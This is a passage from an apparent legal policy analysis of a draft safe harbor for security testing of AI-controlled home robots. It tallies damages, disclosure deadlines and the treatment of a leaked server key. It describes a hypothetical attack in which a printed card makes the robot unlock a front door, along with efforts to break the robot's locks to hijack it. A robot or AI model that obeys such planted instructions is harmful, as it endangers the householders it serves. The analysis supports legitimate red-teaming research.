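Flaws in behaviour are harder to handle. Suppose the laboratory finds a sentence that makes the robot unlock the front door when it is printed on a card. Publishing the sentence would give burglars all they need to carry out the attack. The maker may have to retrain the model, and even then a reworded card may work. The laboratory could still publish after 180 days, which would give the regulator time to demand a recall or tell owners to disable the door function. Without a deadline, a slow maker could keep its customers ignorant indefinitely. The draft accepts the risk that, if neither the maker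 nor the regulator has acted by then, publication could help someone get into a house.

**Reckless testers.** Anyone can claim good faith, and it is hard to disprove. The draft therefore relies mostly on things a court can check, such as a dated plan, a list of hazards, a barrier and a working power switch. Someone who lets a robot wave a knife around a shared office would fail the site condition, even if she meant well. A sealed plan also makes it harder to invent a research purpose after getting caught. But a tester with perfect paperwork may still be careless, and a regulator would learn that only from injury reports.

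### The laboratory's acts, one by one

| Act | Present law | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms that forbid reverse engineering | A court may enforce them | They don't bar compliant tests |
| Breaking the three locks to look for ways to hijack the robot | The research exemption applies, with some doubt about the model's weights | Protected |
| Breaking them to find ordinary requests that cause injuries | Probably exempt, but the maker could contest it | Protected |
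| Paying a specialist to break them | Her service may violate the tool ban | Protected |
| Talking to the robot and showing it cards near a dummy | Very unlikely to be circumvention; the usual duty of care applies | Lawful, but the site conditions apply if the laboratory wants protection for the study |
| Finding the server key while examining the firmware | Part of the research if the unlocking was exempt | Protected |
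| Using the key on the maker's servers | Probably not circumvention, but risky under computer crime law | Protected for the fewest attempts needed, on the laboratory's own account |
| Using it to open another customer's camera | Probably a CFAA violation | Not protected without that customer's consent |
| Publishing the findings | Generally lawful, though code that extracts the model may break the tool ban | Protected after the waiting period, but not for public release of extraction code |

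If the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reads the 2024 decision correctly, the spoken and visual tests carry the least legal risk of any part of the study today. For these tests, the barrier around the dummy matters more than any exemption.

The unlocking carries the financial risk. If a court held that the exemption covered none of it, statutory damages for twelve circumventions would be:

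- at least 12 × $200 = $2,400;
- at most 12 × $2,500 = $30,000.

If the court decided only that the weights were not a program, the university would owe between $800 and $10,000 for the four times the laboratory broke the model's own lock. A judge might count the violations differently, because the statute doesn't define a single act of circumvention. The university would owe nothing if it proved that it didn't know, and had no reason to believe, it was breaking the law. A repeat violation could raise the maximum from $30,000 to $90,000.

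A copyright claim could cost more. Statutory damages for infringement run from $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If the court treated the firmware and the model as two works, the range would be $1,500 to $60,000, or up to $300,000 for wilful infringement. The maker could claim these sums only if it had registered its copyrights in time, and it would get nothing if the copying was fair use. If the case reached trial, legal fees would probably exceed the circumvention damages. Under the draft, the laboratory would owe no damages on either claim if it met the conditions.

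The researcher who found the server key has the hardest decision. Today she would be wise to report the key without trying it. If she logged in once, saw that the key worked and told the maker, the maker could still sue her and a state prosecutor could charge her, although the Justice Department's policy would probably spare her from a federal charge.

The draft would let her use the key to look up the laboratory's own robot, which is usually enough to prove the flaw. If the key opened every customer's records at once and she could not limit what she saw, she would have to stop at the login and report it. If she looked through strangers' floor plans anyway, she would lose protection for that, but the maker could not use it to sue her for breaking the locks on the laboratory's own robot.
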